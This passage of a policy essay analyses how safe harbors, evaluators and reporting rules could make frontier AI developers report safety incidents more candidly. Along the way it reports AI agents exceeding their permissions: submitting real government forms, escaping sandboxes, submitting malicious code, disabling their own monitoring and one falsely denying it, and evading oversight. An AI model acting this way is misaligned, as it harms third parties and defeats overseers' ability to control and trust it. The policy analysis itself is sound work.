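OpenAI was less forthcoming with Congress. After the Hugging Face incident, Democratic representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar asked whether the company knew of similar cases, and Ryan later said it had refused to answer. OpenAI did reply on 31 August, and pointed to its public presentation, blog post and technical reports. Casar's office called the reply insufficient because it omitted the logs he had requested, and said it revealed "significant security errors". The partial admission therefore gave a critic something to quote. But the two representatives belonged to the minority party and had little power to compel an answer, so OpenAI may simply have seen little reason to cooperate.

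### Incidents that officials might never have traced

OpenAI's delay in reporting the Australian breach is hard to attribute to any one cause. Part of the delay came before the company noticed the breach. The prime minister later described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI may have feared such a reaction during the month it waited after noticing the breach, but it reported the breach by emailing a general inbox, which suggests carelessness or a lack of contacts more than a careful effort to manage officials.

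Anthropic's visa disclosure is the strongest evidence against a chill. The company had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Over two periods it filed 20 incomplete applications, which Anthropic itself reported to the government. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

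After its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic had more reason than most developers to fear the federal government. Officials who saw a few unfinished applications would probably not have connected them with an AI test. If fear of state leverage usually outweighed the reasons to report, we would expect Anthropic to have kept quiet about this incident.

But Anthropic had other reasons to speak. By September, volunteers were searching for traces of AI agents across the web. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who told his own AI agent to look for traces of the wiki agents and was sharing new sites within hours. Those searches covered public pages, not a government department's form submissions, so they only partly explain Anthropic's candor. Employees who knew about the applications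 could also have talked.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November, and that may have outweighed any fear of the government. Investors could have sued if they later discovered that the company had concealed an incident involving the State Department. Anthropic also markets itself as safety-conscious, which gave it another reason to disclose. Its October disclosure therefore shows that fear of the government did not prevent a report, but the company may still have been afraid.

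The Philadelphia delay is easier to explain, since most of it came before Anthropic noticed the false tip. Better monitoring, rather than a promise of leniency, would have shortened it.

Anthropic disclosed other cases at the same time. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), it said that its models had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping, and that it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. In a July test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project, which the company bluntly called "a severe form of dishonesty". But because the institute ran the test, Anthropic could not have hidden the incident from the UK government.

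### Publishing while officials investigate

In the autumn, OpenAI had good reason to stop publishing incidents. On 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to the company, raising the possibility of a federal crime and accusing it of limiting the independent audit. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general opened an investigation that month and then subpoenaed OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly stepping up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

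OpenAI kept publishing anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases by 16 October. Four days later the company described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Volunteering this suggests that the company was not trying to give investigators as little as possible.

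The timing is also consistent with the view that fear compels disclosure. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June. OpenAI published them months later, after outsiders had exposed the wiki, the company had promised a new disclosure policy, and the White House had warned developers against delay. Those three events happened within a few weeks, and nobody outside the company can tell which pressure mattered most. Outsiders also can't tell from the published cases how many others OpenAI left out.

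In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A company afraid of what the state might do with its reports would be unlikely to ask for a stricter law. But such a request is easy to make, and a broader reporting duty would also make rivals reveal the kind of incident OpenAI had already had to explain.

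Arnold and Llerena warned in July that companies offering information voluntarily would draw more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. The investigations seem to support their warning, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in before OpenAI said anything, and officials would probably have investigated an attack on that scale even if OpenAI had published only two sentences about it. The trade commission's reported inquiry also covered other developers, so saying less in public did not necessarily keep a company out of it.

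TNW's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* describes a different kind of guardedness, in which OpenAI publishes categories of risk but withholds specific incidents. The company disclosed that its new Astra model sometimes tries to evade oversight, days after declining to disclose the wiki breakout. Such a general warning contains no date, victim or decision for an investigator to examine. It can also protect a company's reputation, because customers may find a possible risk less alarming than an actual event. OpenAI had published specific incidents by October, so the pattern did not last.

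OpenAI may also have failed to publish risk assessments that it had promised, including one on loss of control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made this claim in mid-September, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). If the watchdog is right, OpenAI does not seem to have been very afraid of California's fine for breaking a published safety framework. It would then resemble the drug companies that sent the FDA thousands of late reports.

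Developers can avoid such accusations by promising less. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development under certain conditions. Fear of liability would explain this, but so would competition, since a company that pauses alone falls behind.

### Employees who fear their employer

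Three former members of OpenAI's safety staff have described a chill inside the company, but they blamed the company rather than a government. OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October. A week later, they wrote in a joint letter that such abrupt firings were "chilling the open culture" there and making colleagues afraid to speak (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

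Two of the three employees OpenAI fired, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, who was also METR's technical contact, said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face. It has not said what the specific violations were, so outsiders cannot judge who is right.

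Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the remaining staff may believe otherwise. An engineer who thinks a frank conversation with an evaluator could get them fired will probably put less in writing, so the company's lawyers will have less to edit. A regulator's promise not to fine OpenAI would not protect that engineer.

After the firings, Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This claim is too strong, since outsiders found the wiki and Hugging Face announced its own break-in, but it is much closer to the truth for incidents that never leave a company's systems.

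### What METR could not publish

METR's work on Anthropic allows a rare comparison of a developer's risk report with its internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and said it understated the acceleration.

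Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers speed up too. That is a plausible commercial reason for the redactions, and also a safety reason if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. It explains the August understatement less well, because a company can say roughly how fast it is moving without revealing its methods.

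Fear of the government might explain the understatement. If a government learned that AI was rapidly improving AI, it might restrict Anthropic's research or exports, so the company had a reason to play the finding down. There is no direct evidence that it did so. Other possible explanations are that acceleration is hard to measure and that METR examined the company two months later, with newer data. The approaching share sale is a weaker explanation, since investors would usually welcome faster progress.

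Five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic acknowledged in an amended filing for the share sale that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The policy counts either an observed or an expected speed-up. Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It therefore accepted that it had met the threshold without accepting METR's estimate of what had already happened. Anthropic's lawyers may have been cautious, or the company may have read the evidence differently from METR.

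It would help to know whether any government has seen the redacted evidence. When Tesla withheld its crash descriptions from the public, the federal regulator could still read them. If officials can read what Anthropic removed, the company was probably guarding against rivals. If they can't, the redactions keep that evidence from the government too, whatever Anthropic intended.

### Developers that have disclosed little

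METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives an idea of how much developers' disclosures differed earlier in 2026. Of its 24 incidents, all taken from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, and three came from an OpenAI blog post. In many cases the public details were so thin that METR had trouble grading the incident. Both companies face the same American laws, so the difference probably has more to do with their publishing policies than with fear of the government. But 13 of Anthropic's 21 cases came from the card for a single model, and one thorough document can make a company look much more candid than its rival.

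Developers taking part in a METR assessment in February and March also shared two incidents anonymously. If fear of punishment were holding back many reports, they might have shared more under anonymity. This is weak evidence against a chill, though, because a detailed account could easily identify the developer it came from.

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. KQED cautioned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers did not mean they had none. Google's later admission about its Gemini model's hacks confirmed the point. When a developer reports nothing, outsiders can't tell whether its containment is good, its monitoring is poor, or it is concealing failures. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, but the law is not yet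 in force, so there are no filings to test this against.

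## Which rules would make AI safety reports more candid?

On 12 November 2026, the White House's AI task force urged federal agencies to allow at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" to companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) relays the proposal from a summary by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. About a month earlier, the task force had warned AI companies that it would not tolerate delay.

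The proposal rests on the view that fear makes companies less candid. According to 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a Chinese news story based on an anonymous official's account, the task force thought that agencies' standards for opening a case might be outdated and might discourage the sharing of important information. The official gave no example of a company withholding information for this reason.

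### Whom does the promise cover?

Accounts of the recommendation disagree about who would benefit. The anonymous official described the leniency as an incentive for AI companies to report major safety incidents. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), relying on a spokesperson's statement, reports that Emil Michael, the defense official building the reporting system, described progress on national standards for AI developers. Separately, the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy firms, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Newsroom America's summary describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks.

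A bank hacked by an AI agent would probably benefit under all three versions, but the agent's developer clearly benefits only under the anonymous official's version. On a narrow reading, the promise would have protected Hugging Face after the July break-in but not OpenAI. It might also not apply when an agent deceives its monitors without breaking into anything, since that may not be a cybersecurity incident. A cautious lawyer would tell developers to assume the promise doesn't cover them until an agency says otherwise in writing.

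The summary also mentions stronger protection for infrastructure operators against "punitive regulatory or administrative action". That wording could cover more than fines, perhaps including the loss of a license or a contract, so a developer worried about state leverage would want the same protection.

### Can a developer believe it?

The task force advises agencies, but each agency decides whom to pursue. It helps that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the task force's leaders and attended the meeting. But only days after AI companies' chief executives signed the White House accord in September, the commission signaled that it might take legal action against the companies over product safety. A developer therefore has to trust an official whose agency may be preparing a case against it.

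Twelve months of leniency is also short compared with the five years that federal agencies generally have to seek a civil penalty. The published accounts do not settle whether the leniency permanently protects every report filed during the year or only delays enforcement. Permanent protection would be worth much more, because with a delay, a company that reports in December 2026 could still face a case in 2028. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act is clearer, since information that companies share before it expires stays protected. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend that act's protections through 2035, so they evidently don't consider a year of leniency a substitute for a statute.

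Even a sincere federal promise would leave many others free to act. California's attorney general has already subpoenaed OpenAI, and New York's financial regulator gains its powers over AI developers on 1 January 2027. A White House recommendation does not bind either of them, the European Commission, a judge hearing a private lawsuit or the next administration. American courts also rarely hold the government to an official's informal assurance.

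The promise still deserves some weight, because the administration wants early warnings and would probably stop getting them if it punished the first company to send one. News of a betrayal would also spread fast, since only six companies signed the accord and their executives meet the same officials. The promise is therefore fairly believable for minor incidents, but less so for an incident that frightens the public, because officials would then be under pressure to punish somebody.

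Agencies could make the offer more credible by defining "good faith" in advance. They could say, for instance, that a company qualifies if it reports within ten days of discovery, answers every factual question and keeps its logs. If officials decide afterwards who acted in good faith, they gain another way to pressure a company they dislike.

### Four designs for a reporting system

GovAI's policy brief of September 2026, by Zaheed Kara, proposes safe harbors as part of a larger scheme. The scheme would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, which the EU's rules do not require. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix what went wrong and share the lessons with the rest of the industry. Trials of safe harbors would encourage early, candid reports.

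The brief also calls for more reliable attribution, meaning ways to trace an agent's actions to the developer responsible. This could do as much for candor as a safe harbor, and it would not require developers to trust anyone's promise. OpenAI could keep quiet about the German wiki for weeks partly because nobody had connected the edits to its agents. If outsiders could quickly identify whose agent had left a trace, the chance of detection would rise and silence would become less attractive, as the reporting inequality implies.

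Wei and Heim would use separate systems for learning and punishment. A voluntary one would collect lessons from the industry, while another would take complaints from citizens and could prompt audits. They also want reports from several kinds of people, because each may know something different. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programs for different aviation workers. In one study of aircraft hitting wildlife, staff of the FAA's air traffic organization supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported. The same study estimated that 91% of collisions were reported to the FAA. But nobody blames pilots for hitting wildlife, so this is weak evidence of how often people report incidents that may be their own fault.

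In an AI incident such as a hacked website, the website's operator could report the dates and an engineer at the developer could report the cause. An agency that receives both accounts can notice what either leaves out. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) likewise proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

Gailmard and colleagues disagree with GovAI about how much reporting should be mandatory. They would start by requiring reports only of narrowly defined, severe events and leave lesser ones to a voluntary system, because broad or vague duties can discourage participation or overwhelm an agency with poor reports. They have reason to worry about government capacity. The US AI Safety Institute, the federal body meant to lead on AI testing, had a budget of $10 million in fiscal 2024, when Amazon alone was investing $4 billion in Anthropic.

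GovAI has the better case on near misses at frontier developers. Gailmard and colleagues designed their system for AI in general, with many possible reporters, whereas a frontier rule would apply to a handful of companies. A voluntary system would also miss the events that matter most here, such as a failed escape that only insiders know about. Gailmard and colleagues' warning about vagueness still applies. If thousands of agents tried to leave their sandboxes last summer, a duty to write up each attempt would produce mostly uninformative reports. Developers could instead send a monthly table of blocked attempts and write a full report only when an agent got past at least one safeguard or tried a route nobody had anticipated.

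The fourth design addresses a limit of safe harbors, which is that waiving a fine cannot offset a company's fear of losing a contract. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the research institute IAPS, suggests that developers could pay a bond when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. The company would then get money back by reporting, at no cost to taxpayers. But whoever decides on the refunds would also have leverage over the company, so an independent body should decide, and the refunds should depend on specific acts, such as filing on time.

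### Matching each tool to a failure

Before choosing among these tools, a regulator has to know whether companies are missing incidents or are afraid to describe them. Leniency does little to help when a company has missed an incident, and better monitoring will not make a frightened company more willing to describe what it found.

| Tool | Failure it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
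| Safe harbor | Companies keep known incidents to themselves | It doesn't cover lawsuits or lost contracts |
| Use restriction | Companies write guardedly because other officials may read the report | Officials cannot forget what they have read |
| Recipient separate from the enforcer | Companies stay silent or write guardedly | The enforcer may learn of a danger too late |
| Structured factual questions | Companies file minimal reports | They cannot recover facts that nobody recorded |
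| Penalty for omissions | Companies file minimal reports | It works only if someone can discover the omission |
| Preserved logs | Companies lose evidence or never look at it | Someone outside must have the access and skill to read them |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies don't look, or leave things out | The developer may control access and redactions |
| Whistleblower channels | Managers conceal what staff know | Staff cannot report what they never noticed |

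Late reports need a different remedy, because a short deadline can leave a report with less information. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that a government should first decide what it will do with a report, because that decision determines the deadline and the questions. American agencies have not coordinated their demands. Healey quotes a federal count of 22 agencies with cyber reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form.

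After an AI incident, the victim urgently needs to know what the agent touched, and other developers urgently need to know how it got out. Both could receive a few facts within a day. An analysis of the cause can wait. It may take weeks, and a company that has to guess early will guess vaguely. The warning to other developers need not go through a regulator. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also stresses getting actionable information to the right people in time. Developers may tell each other more than they would tell an agency that can fine them, although rivalry gives them a different reason to hold back.

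### Who should receive the report?

In aviation, reports increased once they were sent to NASA, which could not punish pilots. The American AI system seems to be taking the opposite approach, since a Defense Department official is building it and his department buys AI models. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, notes that CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, is not on the task force. Experts warned that its absence could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators.

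The obvious alternative places to send reports also have problems. CISA does not buy frontier models on the Pentagon's scale or license their export, but companies largely abandoned its system for sharing threat indicators. The Commerce Department has a center that tests AI models before release, and sending reports there would separate them from the Pentagon's role as a customer, but the same department can restrict a company's exports by letter.

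The National Transportation Safety Board is a better model for serious cases. It investigates crashes but cannot fine anyone, and federal law bars plaintiffs from using its conclusions in a lawsuit for damages, though they can still use the facts its investigators gather. An AI investigation board with the same rule would protect an engineer's frank opinion about the cause without hiding the event from the victims. It should open investigations based on how serious an event was, regardless of who reported it, so that a company couldn't avoid an investigation by keeping quiet.

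There are so few frontier developers that sending reports to a separate recipient cannot keep a developer anonymous. Protection has to work even when everyone knows who filed the report, so it depends on rules about what officials may do.

Such rules are hardest to write for a government that is also a customer. Banning the use of safety reports in purchasing decisions would be dangerous. If a developer reported that its model sometimes disabled monitoring, the Defense Department would need to consider this before installing the model on a military network. The rules need to prevent an agency from using the report to win something unrelated, such as softer contract terms. A workable restriction might let an agency act on a reported danger only in decisions that the danger affects, and require it to give written reasons. It could also require a record of every official who opened the report.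 If the agency then took an unrelated action against the company within a year, it would have to show that it had grounds other than the report.

Even this would not stop all retaliation, because officials can usually find other grounds for acting against a company. A judge found probable retaliation in Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, but both sides had conducted that dispute largely in public. A quiet decision not to renew a contract would leave much less evidence.

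### Outsiders inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a developer for months, with access close to an employee's. They can notice a muted alert that no incident form would cover and check a report against the logs. Evaluators on short visits, like the one OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face break-in, do both less well.

The six companies in the accord have promised something similar. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have independent board committees meet by the end of January, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The companies also set January deadlines for standards on controlling their models, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The accord does not make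 clear what happens to a company that misses a deadline.

If each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one under which auditors in Gujarat routinely reported dirty plants as clean. The Indian remedy could work for AI even though there are few developers. They could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors, protect them from dismissal and have a second team repeat some of the checks. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who understand these systems and have no ties to the companies.

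Redaction also needs a rule. A developer may have good commercial or safety reasons to keep an evaluator's evidence from the public, as Anthropic said it had with METR's. It has much less reason to withhold that evidence from a government recipient who would keep it confidential. But if evaluators must tell the government everything they hear, staff will treat them as inspectors and speak less freely. A sensible compromise would have evaluators pass on specified facts, such as an unreported escape, and keep employees' opinions confidential.

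Employees also need protection when they talk to outside evaluators. California's whistleblower protection does not list evaluators among the people staff may tell. An engineer who saw OpenAI dismiss METR's technical contact might well stay quiet, whatever the real reason for the dismissal. Extending the protection to cover disclosures to evaluators would cost governments nothing. It would also make it riskier for managers to conceal incidents, especially near misses that leave no trace outside the company. Managers could respond by telling fewer people about incidents, which is another reason to require companies to preserve their logs.

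### The case against leniency

A safe harbor can excuse negligence. Suppose one developer spends heavily on containment, while another lets its agents escape every few weeks and reports each escape promptly. If neither owes anything, the careless company has saved money at the expense of the people whose systems it damaged. In the invented case, somebody chose to mute the alert, and a regulator may reasonably want to punish that choice.

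Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) makes a related argument in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, though about a Senate bill on telecommunications security rather than the task force's recommendation. He objects to limiting technology firms' liability and the states' enforcement powers while AI systems are exposing weaknesses at an alarming rate. Rising danger is a good reason to keep companies responsible for harm, but also a reason to want early warnings. His argument is therefore stronger against shielding companies from victims' lawsuits than against discounting government fines. If a university loses a week's work to an escaped AI agent, it can still sue over the loss if the government waives a fine, but not if the law shields the company from lawsuits.

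Leniency also attracts trivial reports. Companies that used the EPA's policy mostly reported minor violations. The task force's offer extends to cybersecurity vulnerabilities, which AI tools now find in great numbers. A firm could report hundreds of small flaws and earn a reputation for openness while saying nothing about an agent that had evaded its monitors. To prevent this, the protection should cover only the facts a company reports, so that disclosing minor problems doesn't earn it leniency for serious ones it conceals.

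These objections are better reasons to put conditions on leniency than to refuse it altogether. The EPA denies its discount to repeat offenders and to violations that cause serious harm. An AI version could end the protection if the same weakness caused a second escape after the developer's promised deadline for fixing it. It could be most generous for near misses, which leave no victim to compensate. Refusing leniency for them would add little deterrence, because the agency would be unlikely to discover them unless developers reported them.

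### Why the older lessons only partly transfer

A pilot scheme is hard to judge with so few developers. Researchers in Gujarat could divide 473 plants at random, but with six AI companies, one unusual chief executive or one bad month could explain any difference between those with a safe harbor and those without. The number of reports would also rise if monitoring improved, even if companies were no more candid. Evaluators would learn more from GovAI's trials if they drew a random sample of logs from every company, identified the incidents themselves, and then checked how many the company had reported and how fully.

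A second difficulty is defining an incident. Doctors may doubt whether a drug caused a patient's death but not that the patient died, whereas AI developers can disagree about whether an incident happened at all, as when OpenAI considered the German wiki similar to what it had already disclosed. Asking companies to judge severity encourages them to understate it. A rule could instead list observable events, such as an agent reaching a network it had no permission to use, using a password nobody gave it or switching off a monitor. Companies would still argue about borderline cases, but it would be harder for them to claim that an escape was not an incident because it did no harm.

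A developer can record nearly everything an AI agent does, whereas a pilot's memory of a near miss fades within hours. If the law required developers to keep those records and let someone independent read them, outsiders could check far more of an AI report than NASA could check of a pilot's.

### One near miss under three regimes

Only the developer's staff could know about the invented agent's failed attempt in January to escape through the update proxy. Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a weakness like this can bring a $1 million fine, and that concealing a reportable event can bring another $1 million. Suppose also that a full report carries a 2% chance of a $10 million loss through government leverage, and a minimal report a 0.5% chance.

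Under a punitive regime, the developer must report near misses and gets no protection for doing so. It is fined for the weakness half the time after a full report and a fifth of the time after a vague one. Officials discover one in ten concealed near misses, and then fine the developer for both the weakness and the concealment.

The lenient regime makes reporting voluntary and imposes no fine for anything a company reports. A company that doesn't report a weakness still has a one in ten chance of being caught, but then owes only the fine for the weakness itself.

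The mixed regime requires the report and waives the fine for any weakness the developer discloses, but fines the developer $1 million for leaving out a listed fact. Preserved logs and embedded evaluators raise the chance of discovering that a developer stayed silent or left something out to one in four. A use restriction halves the risk from leverage.

| Regime | Silence | Minimal report | Full report |
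|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive | **$200,000** | $250,000 | $700,000 |
| Lenient | $100,000 | **$50,000** | $200,000 |
| Mixed | $500,000 | $275,000 | **$100,000** |

The cheapest choice in each row is in bold. The agency hears nothing in the punitive regime and receives a sentence about an unsuccessful network request in the lenient one. It learns about the proxy in January only in the mixed regime, two months before the agent gets through and in time to warn other developers with the same setup.

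A developer could also avoid the choice by not watching for failed attempts. It would then have nothing to conceal and would risk only the fine for the weakness. In the punitive regime, not watching costs an expected $100,000, which is less than any option open to a developer that knows of the attempts. In the mixed regime it costs $250,000, so the developer would do better to watch if watching costs less than $150,000.

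The mixed regime depends most on the penalty for omissions and the ban on fining the developer for what it discloses. If either is removed, the developer returns to a minimal report. The use restriction and the better checking can partly replace each other. With these numbers, a full report remains the developer's best choice if one of them is removed, but not if both are.

The result also depends heavily on how much the government could take. If the loss from leverage were more than about $33 million instead of $10 million, the minimal report would again be cheapest. A canceled contract or an export restriction could easily cost that much. For a possible loss of $100 million, the penalties for omission and concealment would each have to exceed $3 million to prevent this, which is more than California or New York can impose for a single violation. Fines of that size would also give companies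 more reason to flood the agency with defensive reports. A government that wants candor about the most serious problems would do better to limit its leverage than to keep raising fines.
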